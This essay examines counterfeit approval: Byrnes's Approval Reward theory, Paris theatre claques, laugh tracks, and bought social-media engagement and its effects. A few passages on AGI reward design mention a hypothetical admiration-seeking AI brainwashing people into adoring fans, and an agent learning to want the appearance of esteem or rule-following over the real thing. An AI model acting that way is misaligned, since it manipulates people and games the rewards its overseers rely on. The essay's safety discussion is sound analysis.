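# Counterfeit Approval: Like Counts, Hired Applause, Flattering Chatbots and Approval-Driven AGI

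## How approval becomes a reward and what counts as counterfeit

People take applause, likes and compliments as signs that somebody thinks well of them. Most people enjoy these signs and will go to some trouble to get more. But the sign and the good opinion can each occur without the other. Suppose a theatre manager pays people in the balcony to clap loudly after a singer's aria. The singer may well be delighted, but the people clapping have no particular opinion of her singing.

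*Esteem* here means a person's actual good opinion of someone. An *approval cue* is an observable sign that people usually take as evidence of esteem, and *counterfeit approval* is an approval cue that occurs without the esteem people infer from it. The *recipient* is the one the cue is directed at, in this case the singer.

How much a cue proves depends on how often it would have turned up anyway. Probability theory puts this as a rule for updating odds:

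odds of esteem after the cue = odds before × P(cue, given esteem) ÷ P(cue, given no esteem)

If four in five admirers clap, and one in ten unimpressed listeners claps out of politeness, then a clap multiplies the odds that a listener admires the singer by eight. A hired clapper claps either way, so both probabilities are 1 and his clap leaves the odds unchanged. Even if he happens to love the aria, his clap is no evidence of it, because he would have clapped anyway. A singer who doesn't know he was paid will still multiply the odds by eight.

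### From cue to reward

Applause can please the singer as approval only if she hears it and takes it to mean that the people in the balcony liked what she did. The pleasure comes with the second step. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, gives the example of someone important making a confusing remark that the listener realises an hour later was a compliment. The pleasure arrives at that moment, without any new sight or sound.

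The inference is also about a particular mind. If Jun tells Carlos that Xiu thinks he is cute, Carlos may be happy for a week, but he may not care if Jun names Fang instead. His reaction depends on whose opinion Jun reports, not on what Jun thinks of him.

### Reward functions and brain-like AGI

Byrnes describes all this in the language of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. The code that produces this number, called the reward function, is usually short but has a large effect on what the program learns. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games through practice. It gets better at winning when the reward is +1 for a win and –1 for a loss, but better at losing if a programmer swaps the two signs.

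Byrnes thinks the human brain also has a reward function, which evolved. It makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, along with dozens of other things. He uses "reward" only for a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese triggers reward signals in a mouse if it is hungry, but the cheese itself is not a reward. Similarly, applause can lead to a reward but is not one itself.

When an idea is active in the mind just before a reward, it comes to seem good in itself, and it keeps that appeal only as long as it continues to predict reward. So what people learn to want depends on what triggers the reward. A singer whose reward came reliably with the sound of clapping would learn to want clapping. If the reward came only when she believed that people had enjoyed her singing, she would learn to want them to enjoy it, and clapping would interest her as a clue that they had.

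Byrnes studies human social life because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do the whole range of things human intelligence can do. A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that learns the way he thinks the brain learns, by building a model of the world, planning with it, and updating continually from reward. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) describes such a system as having a slot in its source code where programmers can put any reward function they like. He expects the wrong reward function to produce an AGI that is callously indifferent to human welfare, and he says nobody yet knows what the right one would be.

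An essay in the magazine Asterisk, largely sympathetic to Byrnes, points out that many researchers expect large language models to reach AGI without continual learning of this kind. If they are right, his model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety, though it could still be right about people.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes calls the relevant part of the human reward function Approval Reward. It is positive when someone else seems to feel good while thinking about you or dealing with you, and negative when they seem to feel bad. In his usual example, which appears in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), you and a woman called Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. If Zoe seems pleased, that feels good. After enough such moments, you want Zoe to like you and what you are doing. Byrnes traces much of human behavior to this reward,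 including seeking credit, dodging blame, chasing status, following norms and taking pride in following them.

Approval Reward has a close relative, Sympathy Reward, which is pleasure at a friend's pleasure whatever the friend happens to be thinking about. Byrnes thinks that one circuit in the brain produces both. He set the circuit out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), starting from a puzzle. Whatever Carlos knows about Xiu, he learned, and the knowledge sits in his cortex in a form peculiar to him. The parts of the brain that issue rewards, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, are mostly inborn and hold no concept of Xiu or of being cute. Yet the news about Xiu produces a reward. The proposed solution goes roughly like this:

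1. Inborn detectors respond to crude signs of another person, such as a face, a voice, a way of walking or eye contact. They switch on a signal that amounts to "I am thinking of another human being".
2. Other circuits learn to predict that signal, and in time they can set it off themselves. Thinking about Xiu is then enough, with nobody in the room.
3. While the signal is on, attention to one's own bodily feelings lapses for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that the cortex represents in that gap belongs to its picture of the other person. A trace of pleasure there means that Xiu seems pleased.
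4. The apparent pleasure becomes a reward. Its sign depends on whether the other person registers as friend or enemy. Its size depends on a brief jump in arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them.

Byrnes writes no equation, but the last step comes to something like:

reward ≈ (friend +, enemy –) × (arousal) × (how pleased the other person seems)

The circuit has no separate way to detect whether Xiu's pleasure is about Carlos, but Byrnes argues that it doesn't need one. Eye contact, a face turning towards you and somebody saying "hey" all trigger the detectors strongly, and they tend to happen when the other person has you in mind. Most of the strong rewards therefore come at those moments, and people learn to want others to be pleased with *them*. If that is how it works, a beaming face turned towards you might provide some of the reward of a compliment, whatever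 the person is pleased about.

The arousal term explains why some people's approval matters much more than others'. Byrnes uses "friends and idols" as shorthand for people who register as both friendly and important. He mentions that his nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration "like a drug" but barely cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. Byrnes used to think we want people's approval in proportion to how much we admire them. He now thinks it depends on how high the stakes feel, which would explain why approval from a boss we only mildly like can still please us so much.

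Imagined approval is also rewarding, though less strongly. Byrnes suspects that thousands of times a day, often without noticing, most people imagine how they would look to an admirer because it gives them a small, immediate reward. Whenever someone he respected praised one of his posts, he felt a strong urge to reread it, and he eventually decided that he was picturing that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

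Nobody has observed the approval circuit. Byrnes says that his confidence falls as his argument proceeds, and he calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". The abstract of the preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still offers only to "sketch an answer". Asterisk calls the wider theory "far from validated in its details" but lists findings that fit it, including that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem hold a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types, as one might expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. That finding supports the general division between a part of the brain that learns and a part that steers, but not the specific approval circuit.

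The theory is also hard to test. When a reader of *Social drives 1* suggested experiments, including one on whether stage fright grows with the number of faces a performer can see, Byrnes replied that he could explain almost any result. If nervous performers looked at the audience more, he could say that eye contact causes stage fright, and if they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding what frightens them. Byrnes was candid about this, but it is a real weakness. The everyday claim that people enjoy believing they are liked, and act accordingly, is plausible without a hypothalamic circuit, but his account of the mechanism is best treated as one researcher's well-worked-out guess.

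### Three ways to counterfeit approval

The last term in the rough equation above is how pleased the other person *seems*, and the equation leaves out how pleased they actually are. Any creature that has to infer other people's feelings from the outside must likewise rely on how they seem, whether or not Byrnes is right about the brain's wiring. A counterfeit can enter this process at more than one point.

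An **empty cue**, such as a like from a bot, has no approving mind behind it. The recipient may wrongly believe that somebody is there. People are prone to this mistake even when nobody is trying to deceive them, because the inborn detectors are crude and, as Byrnes notes, people can feel for teddy bears.

An **insincere cue** comes from a real person who doesn't feel what the cue suggests, such as a paid applauder in the balcony. The singer knows there are people up there but is wrong about what they think. These counterfeits have an advantage over bots because a live person supplies the face, voice and eye contact. Byrnes observes that anyone who cares about other people's feelings can be manipulated by a skilled actor.

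**Induced approval** is real esteem that somebody has produced by manipulating the person who feels it. Suppose the singer falsely spreads the word that she is performing with a high fever, and the audience sincerely admires her courage and applauds it. She correctly infers from the clapping that there are minds in the hall, that they approve, and that they approve of her. The fault is that she got them to approve by deceiving them.

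That makes induced approval a borderline case. All performers try to influence their audiences, and nobody objects to good lighting. A natural test is whether the audience would still approve after learning how its approval came about. Approval won with good lighting passes this test, but approval won with the fever story does not. The test stops working, however, when the manipulation is most thorough. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes worries about a superhuman AI that wants admiration and brainwashes people into being adoring fans. Those fans might still adore the AI after learning exactly what it had done to them.

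### Deceiving the recipient and deceiving onlookers

In the story so far, the manager paid for the applause behind the singer's back, so she was the one deceived. More often, performers probably buy the applause themselves and know that it is bought, as did singers who paid the claque, the organised applauders of the Paris theatres. Such a buyer hopes to deceive *onlookers*, third parties who see the cue and judge the recipient by it, such as the rest of the audience, the critics or the manager of a bigger theatre.

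A singer who buys applause need not feel any Approval Reward from it. She may simply want it to fool a critic and lead to a better contract. But bought applause can also produce something closer to real approval, because people tend to admire what others around them admire, especially people they look up to. If paid clapping from the balcony persuades listeners in the stalls that she has a great voice, they may come to admire it and applaud sincerely. Insincere cues aimed at onlookers will then have produced induced approval, which the singer can enjoy without any false belief about what her audience feels.

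People sometimes counterfeit approval for themselves, with no onlookers. Byrnes gives the example of people who write themselves into fan fiction and have the hero compliment them. They know the compliment is empty. That they write it anyway suggests that such a cue can give a little pleasure even to someone who isn't fooled by it, perhaps because visceral reactions can outlast a change of belief. In a debate Byrnes imagines, the more hopeful side replies that this is very uncommon.

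### Cue or belief

Evolution somehow settled what triggers the reward humans get from approval. For a brain-like AGI, someone would have to specify the trigger. Byrnes says in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that such a system would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers put one in, and that nobody knows how to do that.

Cues are easy to reward because a program can count clicks on a thumbs-up button or detect smiles on video. But if the code has only cues to go on, rewarding the agent when people esteem it is the same as rewarding it when people appear to esteem it. Byrnes describes a similar problem with honesty in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function can respond only to lies that are detected. He also predicts that if a trainer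 secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would learn to want to be *noticed* following the rules rather than take pride in following them.

The alternative is to tie the reward to what the agent believes about somebody's feelings. Byrnes thinks that human Approval Reward works somewhat like this, since it responds to a person's thoughts as well as to what the person sees and hears. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he discusses a thought experiment about an AI and some aliens, and concludes that the reward function has to be aimed at the right target, in that case the belief that the aliens are happy. An agent built this way should get no reward from applause it knows was bought, as long as its reactions keep up with its beliefs. It could still be wrong about who is pleased, and it would have no protection against induced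 approval, where the belief is true. Much therefore depends, for any AGI that runs on approval, on whether its reward responds to the cue or to its belief about what someone feels.

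## Hired applause in theatres and recorded laughter

The singers and directors who paid for a claque knew its applause was bought, so it was useful to them mainly for its effect on the rest of the audience.

### From Nero to the Paris agency

Nero's biographer Suetonius writes that the emperor recruited more than five thousand young commoners to applaud whenever he sang. Nero divided them into troops and had them learn several styles of clapping, with names such as "the bees" and "the roof-tiles". The historian Tacitus adds that soldiers stood among the seats and hit people whose clapping slackened. This hardly counts as deception, since the audience knew that the applause was organised and enforced.

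The lawyer Pliny the Younger described a practice closer to the later theatre claque. In a letter written around AD 100, he complained that two of his servants had applauded a speaker in court the day before for three denarii each. He told his friend that there was no need to listen to the speeches, because the man who got the most applause was sure to be the worst speaker.

*A Brief History of the Claque* (1964) draws on these Roman writers and notes that the French knew about the precedent. Parisians often called hired applauders "Romans". Encyclopaedias commonly link the Roman and French practices through the sixteenth-century poet Jean Daurat, who supposedly remembered Nero's example and gave away tickets to his own play in return for promises of applause. The story probably rests on a confusion of names. Lan, in *Mémoires d'un chef de claque* (1883), names the poet Dorat, who wrote a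 poem about declamation, and *A Brief History of the Claque* cites an 1827 edition of Dorat's works. This Dorat was Claude-Joseph Dorat, who lived two centuries after Jean Daurat. Lan credits him only with pointing out that the claque had arrived in France.

Authors elsewhere also packed their own audiences. The English dramatist Frederick Reynolds estimated that he had given out 150 free tickets for each of his productions, or more than 15,000 over his career. But the claque as a permanent business seems to have started in Paris, by the usual account in 1820, when a Monsieur Sauton opened an agency called Assurance of Dramatic Success. Musical America (1920) complained that people kept blaming the claque on the Italians, who had none even in Rossini's early years.

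### Levasseur at the Opéra

Louis Véron, a doctor turned entrepreneur, ran the Paris Opéra from March 1831 to August 1835, for most of that time at his own financial risk. *Louis Veron and the Finances of the Academie Royale de Musique* (Drysdale, 2000) describes him dismissing staff, cutting salaries and refusing to pay even small bills in full. He also reduced free admission. The house held about 1,900 people, and one official reckoned that under the previous management a non-paying audience could have filled it. The official list of people entitled to free entry soon fell from 502 names to 111.

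Yet the claque's leader, Auguste Levasseur, still got many tickets for his men, according to the music critic George Hall. Véron evidently thought the applause was worth the seats. The Rehearsal Studio (2012), a music blog summarising a book on French grand opera by the historian William Crosten, treats hiring a good claque as part of Véron's business plan.

Levasseur studied the libretto and the score, attended rehearsals with the management's approval, and sometimes suggested changes to a new work. The composer Hector Berlioz wrote scathingly about claqueurs in general but praised "the excellent advice that he gives on many occasions to the authors". Levasseur arrived early for performances, handed out the tickets, put his men where they would have the most effect, and told them when and how to respond. He planned for the enthusiasm to grow through the evening and peak at the final curtain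 calls. He wore bright colours so that his assistants could see him and follow his lead.

The main body of a claque usually sat in the middle of the pit under the great chandelier, so its members were nicknamed "knights of the chandelier". Levasseur also placed people around the auditorium to make the applause sound spontaneous. Timing mattered as much as placement. Lan, who had been going to Paris theatres for more than fifty years, thought a good leader should wait for a chance to revive a listless audience, but never wake a sleeping one with a crash of clapping.

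Different plays needed different reactions. Thomasseau (2008) mentions weepers, who were in charge of the handkerchiefs, and laughers for light comedies. Other members of the claque learned the piece by heart and drew their neighbours' attention to the good parts, or shouted for encores. In one reported trick, a member hissed quietly from a dark corner just as the star finished a difficult passage, and the audience, outraged on her behalf, applauded far harder.

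### Who paid whom

Hall reports that both the management and individual artists paid Levasseur, and that people considered his income comparable to that of the Opéra's stars. According to Drysdale, one of those stars, the ballerina Marie Taglioni, earned 20,000 francs a year under Véron, including a guaranteed bonus, while a new chorus singer earned 500 or 600.

Lan writes that most of the public thought everyone in the claque earned a wage, but only the leader and his lieutenant made money. The others were junior clerks, aspiring artists and the like who wanted to see the show for nothing. The leader gave some of his tickets to experienced members and sold the rest through touts, who offered passers-by a seat for less than the box-office price. An hour before the doors opened, the members gathered in a nearby café, where each paid the lieutenant two sous for a glass of watered wine, so the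 typical member ended the evening slightly out of pocket.

Lan was writing about Paris theatres in general, half a century after Véron, and the arrangements may have changed. But he says that leaders sold the most tickets during a play's first three performances, which fits one detail from Véron's time. When the commission that supervised Véron abolished most free tickets in 1831, it left him some latitude over tickets for the first three performances of any new work.

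Popular histories often print a tariff for the claque's services. Flame Tree Pro's *The Claque* lists ordinary applause at 5 francs, groans at 12.5, and renewed applause or murmurs of alarm at 15. The page gives no source for these prices, and they are hard to reconcile with better evidence. If they were wages for each claqueur, a murmur would have earned about ten days' pay for a new chorus singer, and Lan says that ordinary members got no wages anyway. If they were what a performer paid for the whole group, a round of applause cost less than two seats in the pit, which were 3.60 francs each at Véron's Opéra. The tariff may have a genuine origin, but it is safer not to rely on it.

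Other sums are easier to trace to a source. *A Brief History of the Claque* cites an 1829 memoir that Louis Castel published under the name Robert, in which the narrator pays 6,000 francs for the post of applause leader at the Opéra. Interlude's *The Fight for Spontaneous Applause* cites an 1886 New York Times report that singers and dancers at Vienna's Court Opera regularly gave the head of the claque a percentage of their monthly salaries.

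Performers who refused to pay risked silence or booing. Hall retells a story from the memoirs of the baritone Thomas Allen, who found two men in his dressing room in Florence. They told him that singers traditionally paid for their applause. Allen replied that in England he could get people to clap for free, and he heard no more from them. At La Scala in Milan, a group in the audience booed a tenor who had refused to pay, and he told Hall that he would not be going back. These payments look more like protection money than advertising, and a singer might well have made them without believing that the claque could raise anyone's opinion of her.

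### Whether it worked on the audience

The best story in the claque's favour comes from Vienna in 1924, when the management of the State Opera made its singers promise, on pain of dismissal, to have nothing more to do with the claque. Joseph Wechsberg, then a music student and a claque member, described what followed. The leader, Schostal, told the claque not to clap for any of the singers in *Faust* but to applaud the ballet as hard as they could. The singers got little response, and the ballet got a deafening ovation. The next morning two of the leading women sent their husbands to renew the arrangement, and the other singers soon followed.

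If this is accurate, the paying public applauded little on its own. But Wechsberg was a member of the claque and a professional storyteller, and we can't know how well the singers sang that night. His account of his own audition is similarly ambiguous. He had to start the applause after a baritone's aria in *Rigoletto*, and once he had clapped, "suddenly a cataract of applause was sweeping the house", but he doesn't say how many of the first people to join in were colleagues.

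In other stories, the arranged applause failed. When a rich manufacturer offered Schostal 1,000 schillings to support his wife's debut as Tosca, Schostal refused because she wasn't good enough. The husband bought hundreds of seats and gave them to friends, who clapped in the wrong places until the real audience began to hiss, and her career was over. Lan remembered a melodrama in which a character told his fellow conspirators to meet him "two hours before midnight". Somebody in the pit shouted that he might as well say ten o'clock, and the whole audience laughed. When the claque tried to applaud at the end of the act, whistling drowned it out, and the play did not last past its third act.

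At the Odéon in the 1820s, a playwright's friends fought with Lan's fellow law students on the first night of his play. On the second night, the police filled the pit with their own men to seize anyone who whistled. Instead of whistling, the students bought up every cotton nightcap in the neighbourhood, put them on as the curtain rose, and pretended to snore.

Hired applause could fail badly when it contradicted what the audience already thought, so Schostal's refusal to work for bad singers looks like good business. When a claque turns some singers away, its applause is at least slight evidence of quality, because an experienced judge thought the singer worth supporting, even if the students who clapped had no opinion of their own.

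Experiments give a cleaner test of how far applause can spread by itself. In *The dynamics of audience applause* (2013), Richard Mann and colleagues filmed small groups of students applauding after a talk and compared several mathematical models of their behaviour. In the best-fitting model, a silent listener's chance of starting to clap rose in proportion to the number of people already clapping, wherever those people sat. People also tended to stop when others stopped. The model implied that applause could last much longer after one talk than after an equally good one.

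The starting rule amounts to something like this, where *k* sets the speed:

new clappers per second ≈ *k* × (people clapping) × (people silent)

Suppose the same rule held in a hall of 1,900 people. The time until half the hall was clapping would then be proportional to the natural logarithm of (1,900 − *s*) ÷ *s*, where *s* is the number who start together. The logarithm is about 7.5 for a single clapper and 3.6 for a group of fifty. Fifty people clapping on cue would therefore get half the hall clapping in about half the time a single clapper would take, and in a pause between two arias that might decide whether there was an ovation at all. An opera house differs from a seminar room, though, and the rule leaves out hissing. If the rule did hold, distance would make no difference to how applause spread, so Levasseur's care over where people sat would have mattered mainly for making the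 applause sound natural.

Clapping spread in this study, but people can clap without admiring anything, so the study doesn't show whether other people's reactions change what a listener thinks of a performance. The best evidence here on that question comes from recorded laughter.

### Whose laughter it is

In the early 1950s the American sound engineer Charles Douglass built a machine that played recorded laughs at the press of a key, and producers of television comedies began adding them to their programmes. The laughs came from real people who probably meant them, but they were laughing at some other joke. Nobody is laughing at the joke the viewer has just heard, so this kind of counterfeit is closest to an empty cue.

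Michael Platow and colleagues tested the effect in "It's not funny if they're laughing" (2005). They played students a recording of a stand-up comedian, with or without added laughter. Some students believed the comedian's audience came from a group they belonged to, and others believed it came from a group they did not. Students laughed and smiled more, laughed for longer and rated the material as funnier when they heard laughter they believed came from their own group. Laughter they believed came from outsiders did not have this effect.

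This result goes further than the applause study because the students' ratings changed along with their behaviour. A false cue had produced some real appreciation, a small case of induced approval. But the sound of laughter alone was not enough, since the effect depended on who the students thought was laughing. They seem to have used the laughter as information about what people like themselves found funny.

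By that reasoning, listeners who recognised hired clappers should have taken little notice of them. By Lan's time many people evidently could recognise them, since the public had a nickname for the claque, knew roughly where it sat and believed that all its members were paid. The claque could still have fooled newcomers, or anyone sitting near a well-dressed stranger who seemed to be enjoying himself. But it is unlikely to have deceived most of a regular Paris audience night after night.

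The claque could be useful to audiences without deceiving them. Wechsberg recalled that before his first clap he had "the absurd feeling that everybody would turn around and look at me". Presumably many people who have enjoyed an aria feel something similar and wait for somebody else to begin. A hired clapper solves this problem even for listeners who know he is hired, because they already have an opinion and only need someone to clap with. Applause that starts this way can be sincere. Any deception lies in how loud and long it becomes, since a critic at the back could easily mistake all of it for the audience's own verdict.

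### Defence and decline

Lan argued that the claque encouraged the actors, warmed up a sluggish audience and underlined the best passages. It also helped beginners paralysed by fright and covered the whistles of jealous rivals who came to wreck a first night. He thought the melodrama that failed at "two hours before midnight" had good scenes later on that a more patient audience would have discovered. He contrasted it with *Les Faux Bonshommes*, a comedy whose first two acts made people yawn. The audience kept quiet out of respect for the authors and the cast, a scene in the third act delighted them, and the play ran for about two hundred performances.

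This argument for the claque is weaker than it looks. The comedy succeeded because its audience waited, and Lan doesn't say that hired applause helped. He was also friendly with people in the trade. Still, a first-night audience can turn on a play over one unlucky line, and some organised support might protect a decent play long enough for people to judge it, though it would protect a bad one too.

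The managers Halanzier, at the Opéra, and Carvalho, at the Opéra-Comique, both abolished the claque in the years before Lan wrote, to save the cost of its free seats. At the Opéra the singers, dancers and orchestra screamed "like peacocks", and the managers soon brought the claque back. The performers may have feared silence, or found applause heartening even when they knew it came from the claque.

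Lan admitted that the claque had by then become less useful, because audiences no longer fought over plays and popular theatres were giving it seats they could have sold. French courts refused to uphold contracts between directors and applause leaders, which they considered contrary to public order and good morals. In several theatres women had begun to sit in the pit and the orchestra stalls, and on ordinary nights the managers moved the claque up to the second gallery.

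Bans do not seem to have ended hired applause. When Rudolf Bing took over the Metropolitan Opera in New York in 1950, he found a claque there and put a private detective in the queue for standing-room tickets to investigate it. He eventually concluded that he could not get rid of it, because a singer could always invite people home, and they would turn up at the theatre with valid tickets. In February 1962 the Metropolitan was still giving patrons a notice that blamed noisy demonstrations on "the paid claque" and threatened to cut standing room. Twenty years later, in Palermo, Hall watched fifteen or twenty youths file into a half-empty gallery at the start of an aria, cheer the singer when it ended, and leave until the next important number was nearly over.

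## Purchased followers and fake engagement

Social media platforms show approval as a number next to a name or a post. A seller can raise that number without recruiting any admirers, whereas the youths in the Palermo gallery had to turn up in person. Sellers usually offer followers, likes, comments, shares and views, which marketers call engagement. Software runs most of the accounts that deliver them, so most of what is sold is empty cues.

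### Devumi

The best-known seller was Devumi, an American company that the New York Times exposed in *The Follower Factory* in January 2018. The newspaper estimated that Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated Twitter accounts, sold each one many times, and had supplied customers with more than 200 million followers. The customers included television actors, athletes, pastors and models. The reporters paid $225 for 25,000 followers, or about a penny each. The first 10,000 or so looked like real people, with photographs and home towns. The rest had no pictures and jumbled letters for names.

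At least 55,000 of the accounts copied the name, picture or other details of a real Twitter user. This harmed the people whose identities Devumi used, but it also made the fake followers more convincing to anyone suspicious enough to check their profiles.

In October 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Devumi and its owner, German Calas. According to the complaint, Devumi had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers, from buyers such as actors, athletes, law firm partners and investment professionals. It had also made more than 32,000 sales of fake YouTube views, some to musicians. The settlement set a judgment of $2.5 million, but Calas had to pay only $250,000. The FTC had no specific rule against fake followers at the time, so it relied on its general power to act against deceptive practices.

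### Sellers, buyers and prices

The market for fake engagement continued after Devumi closed. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has been buying fake engagement since 2019 to see what the platforms do about it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes its latest test. In autumn 2025, the centre set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts on non-political subjects, and ordered engagement for them. The posts received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from about 30,000 different accounts. The paper gives the total cost as €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item. It gives the same total for a separate test with adverts, so the unit price is approximate, but even twice that price would be very low.

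Prices vary by type of engagement and by platform. Ten euros would buy about 156,000 views on X but, by an older estimate, only 200 comments on a typical post. For a mix of likes, comments, views and followers, X was the most expensive platform in 2025 and Bluesky the cheapest.

Sellers need a supply of accounts, and most platforms won't open one until the user enters a code texted to a phone number. Other businesses therefore keep thousands of SIM cards to receive these codes, and sell the verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in Science, introduced an index of daily verification prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average verification in the year to July 2025 cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, but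 $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are more expensive and rules on photo ID apply. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another.

The biggest vendors offer bulk orders and customer support, while smaller ones resell accounts or build them up by hand. The Cambridge researchers think the main customer bases are in China and Russia, and the grammar on many of the sites suggests Russian authors. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit followed the NATO team's payments and could trace only four out of ten to the seller. One address, which probably belonged to a seller in Russia, had received about $265,000 over 26 months, or roughly $10,000 a month. The seller probably had other addresses too.

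In an earlier test, reported in *How Social Media Companies Are Failing to Combat Inauthentic Behaviour Online*, NATO StratCom COE researchers judged that more than 90% of purchased engagement served commercial purposes. They also found purchased engagement on 721 political pages and 52 official government pages. In 2025, the accounts that delivered the NATO team's orders also followed Indian politicians and spread praise of China's armed forces.

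Fake followers on a politician's page don't prove that the politician paid for them. A supporter might have bought them, or a rival hoping to embarrass the politician, or the seller might have made its bots look normal by having them follow well-known people. Prices provide some indirect evidence of political demand. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a phone number comes from. Prices on Facebook and Instagram showed no such link, perhaps because buyers there can use accounts registered in any country.

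### What the buyer hopes to gain

The most obvious reason to buy followers is to impress onlookers. An aspiring influencer with 50,000 followers looks like a better hire than one with 500, just as a singer who drew loud applause from the balcony once did.

A buyer may also want to influence a ranking algorithm, the software that decides which posts people see. If the software treats likes as a sign of quality, fake likes could put a post in front of more real people, even if none of them noticed the count. The Cambridge psychologist Jon Roozenbeek lists gaming the algorithms among the uses of bots. Buyers can reasonably expect this to work, but platforms keep most of their ranking rules secret and may discount accounts they distrust, so it is hard to know how often it does.

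Finally, some people may buy followers because a big number makes them feel good, but there is very little evidence about this. Sales records don't show why people buy. In Byrnes's account, a buyer who knows the followers are fake has no reason to feel liked, although people who write themselves compliments in fan fiction evidently get something out of it. Experiments in which researchers secretly gave people artificial followers or votes don't answer the question either, because buyers know they bought theirs.

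The first aim has the best evidence behind it, and that evidence comes from experiments with votes.

### What one false vote does

The best-known test is *Social Influence Bias*, which Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published in *Science* in 2013. They worked with a social news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote or nothing. Because the assignment was random, the comments in each group should have been equally good on average.

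The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had received the artificial upvote. These comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. The artificial downvotes had no lasting effect because other users voted the comments back up. People were apparently more willing to correct unfair criticism than unfair praise.

The increase came partly from people changing their opinion and partly from people voting who would otherwise not have voted. The effect appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics or technology.

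*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2017), by Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger, reports a similar experiment on Reddit, a much larger site. Posts that received a random upvote ended with scores about 11% higher than untreated posts and were 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. A random downvote lowered final scores by about 5%, whereas users of the smaller site had corrected random downvotes. A random upvote on a comment made no reliable difference, which makes it harder to generalise from the 2013 result, since that experiment tested only comments.

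The Reddit experiment also doesn't cleanly separate impressing onlookers from influencing the ranking. In the ranking code that Reddit had made public, a post with a positive score got a rank of roughly:

rank = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (time of posting, in seconds) ÷ 45,000

A new post starts with one vote, its author's own. A second vote adds log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, to its ranking score, as much as posting it nearly four hours later would have. A single early vote therefore gave the post a better position and a slightly higher vote count, and either could have brought in the extra votes.

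Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested a much bigger deception in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They ran a website where people could listen to and download unknown songs, then secretly reversed the popularity chart, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. Most songs then did better or worse according to their false position. But the very best songs gradually recovered, and people downloaded less music overall, presumably because they kept trying highly ranked songs they didn't like.

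These experiments are fairly good evidence that false popularity can attract real approval, at least for a while. It is less clear how far this applies to buying 10,000 followers. A follower count describes a person rather than a post, and people in 2013 may have trusted online numbers more than people do now. The experimenters also added only one vote to each item, which was unlikely to make anyone suspicious.

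### The loop from fake to real

Suppose each visible like brings in *g* further likes from real people, on average, by impressing them or by moving the post up the page. Those real likes are visible too, so they bring in more. If a buyer starts with *F* fake likes and *g* is less than 1, the eventual number of real ones is:

real likes = *F* × (*g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …) = *F* × *g* ÷ (1 − *g*)

A hundred fake likes bring in about 11 real ones if *g* is 0.1, and a hundred if *g* is 0.5. If *g* reaches 1, the total keeps growing until the post runs out of people to reach, which may be what happens when something goes viral. The formula is a simplification, because the tenth like probably impresses people more than the ten-thousandth.

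The loop can turn an empty cue into actual approval, because some of the people it brings in may enjoy the post. Their approval is induced, since they might not have looked without the fake likes. Others may click like because everybody else seems to have done so, which gives the buyer more cues but no more esteem.

The NATO purchase tests can't supply a value for *g*, because the researchers counted the fake engagement and not what followed from it. Their advertising test suggests that attention alone doesn't produce much approval. They spent €130 on adverts run from fake accounts and got 206,234 views, presumably most of them from real people, but only 200 likes, or about one per thousand views. The test also means that a buyer who wants real people to see a post can pay for an ordinary advert instead of hoping that fake likes will bring it to their attention.

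### Where the loop breaks

A platform can stop the loop by removing fake engagement before real people react to it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake engagement and found that sellers delivered about 76.5% of it within 72 hours, down from about 96% in 2024. They take the drop as a sign of better defences. Weeks later, they checked how much of the engagement remained.

| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement still visible after four weeks |
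|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The team gives both figures for TikTok without explaining the difference. On average, the platforms removed just over half of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. But deleting an account doesn't necessarily delete its likes. VKontakte, a Russian network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place, so the totals that people see changed very little.

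User complaints had little effect. When the researchers reported a sample of the remaining accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok removed the fake activity from posts that the researchers sent it directly, but left similar activity on the other posts.

Even a thorough purge of fake likes can come too late, because most posts get most of their attention within a few days, and any real likes they attracted remain. Buyers of followers have more to lose from a purge, because they want the number to stay high for years. After *The Follower Factory* appeared, prominent Twitter users lost more than a million followers within days.

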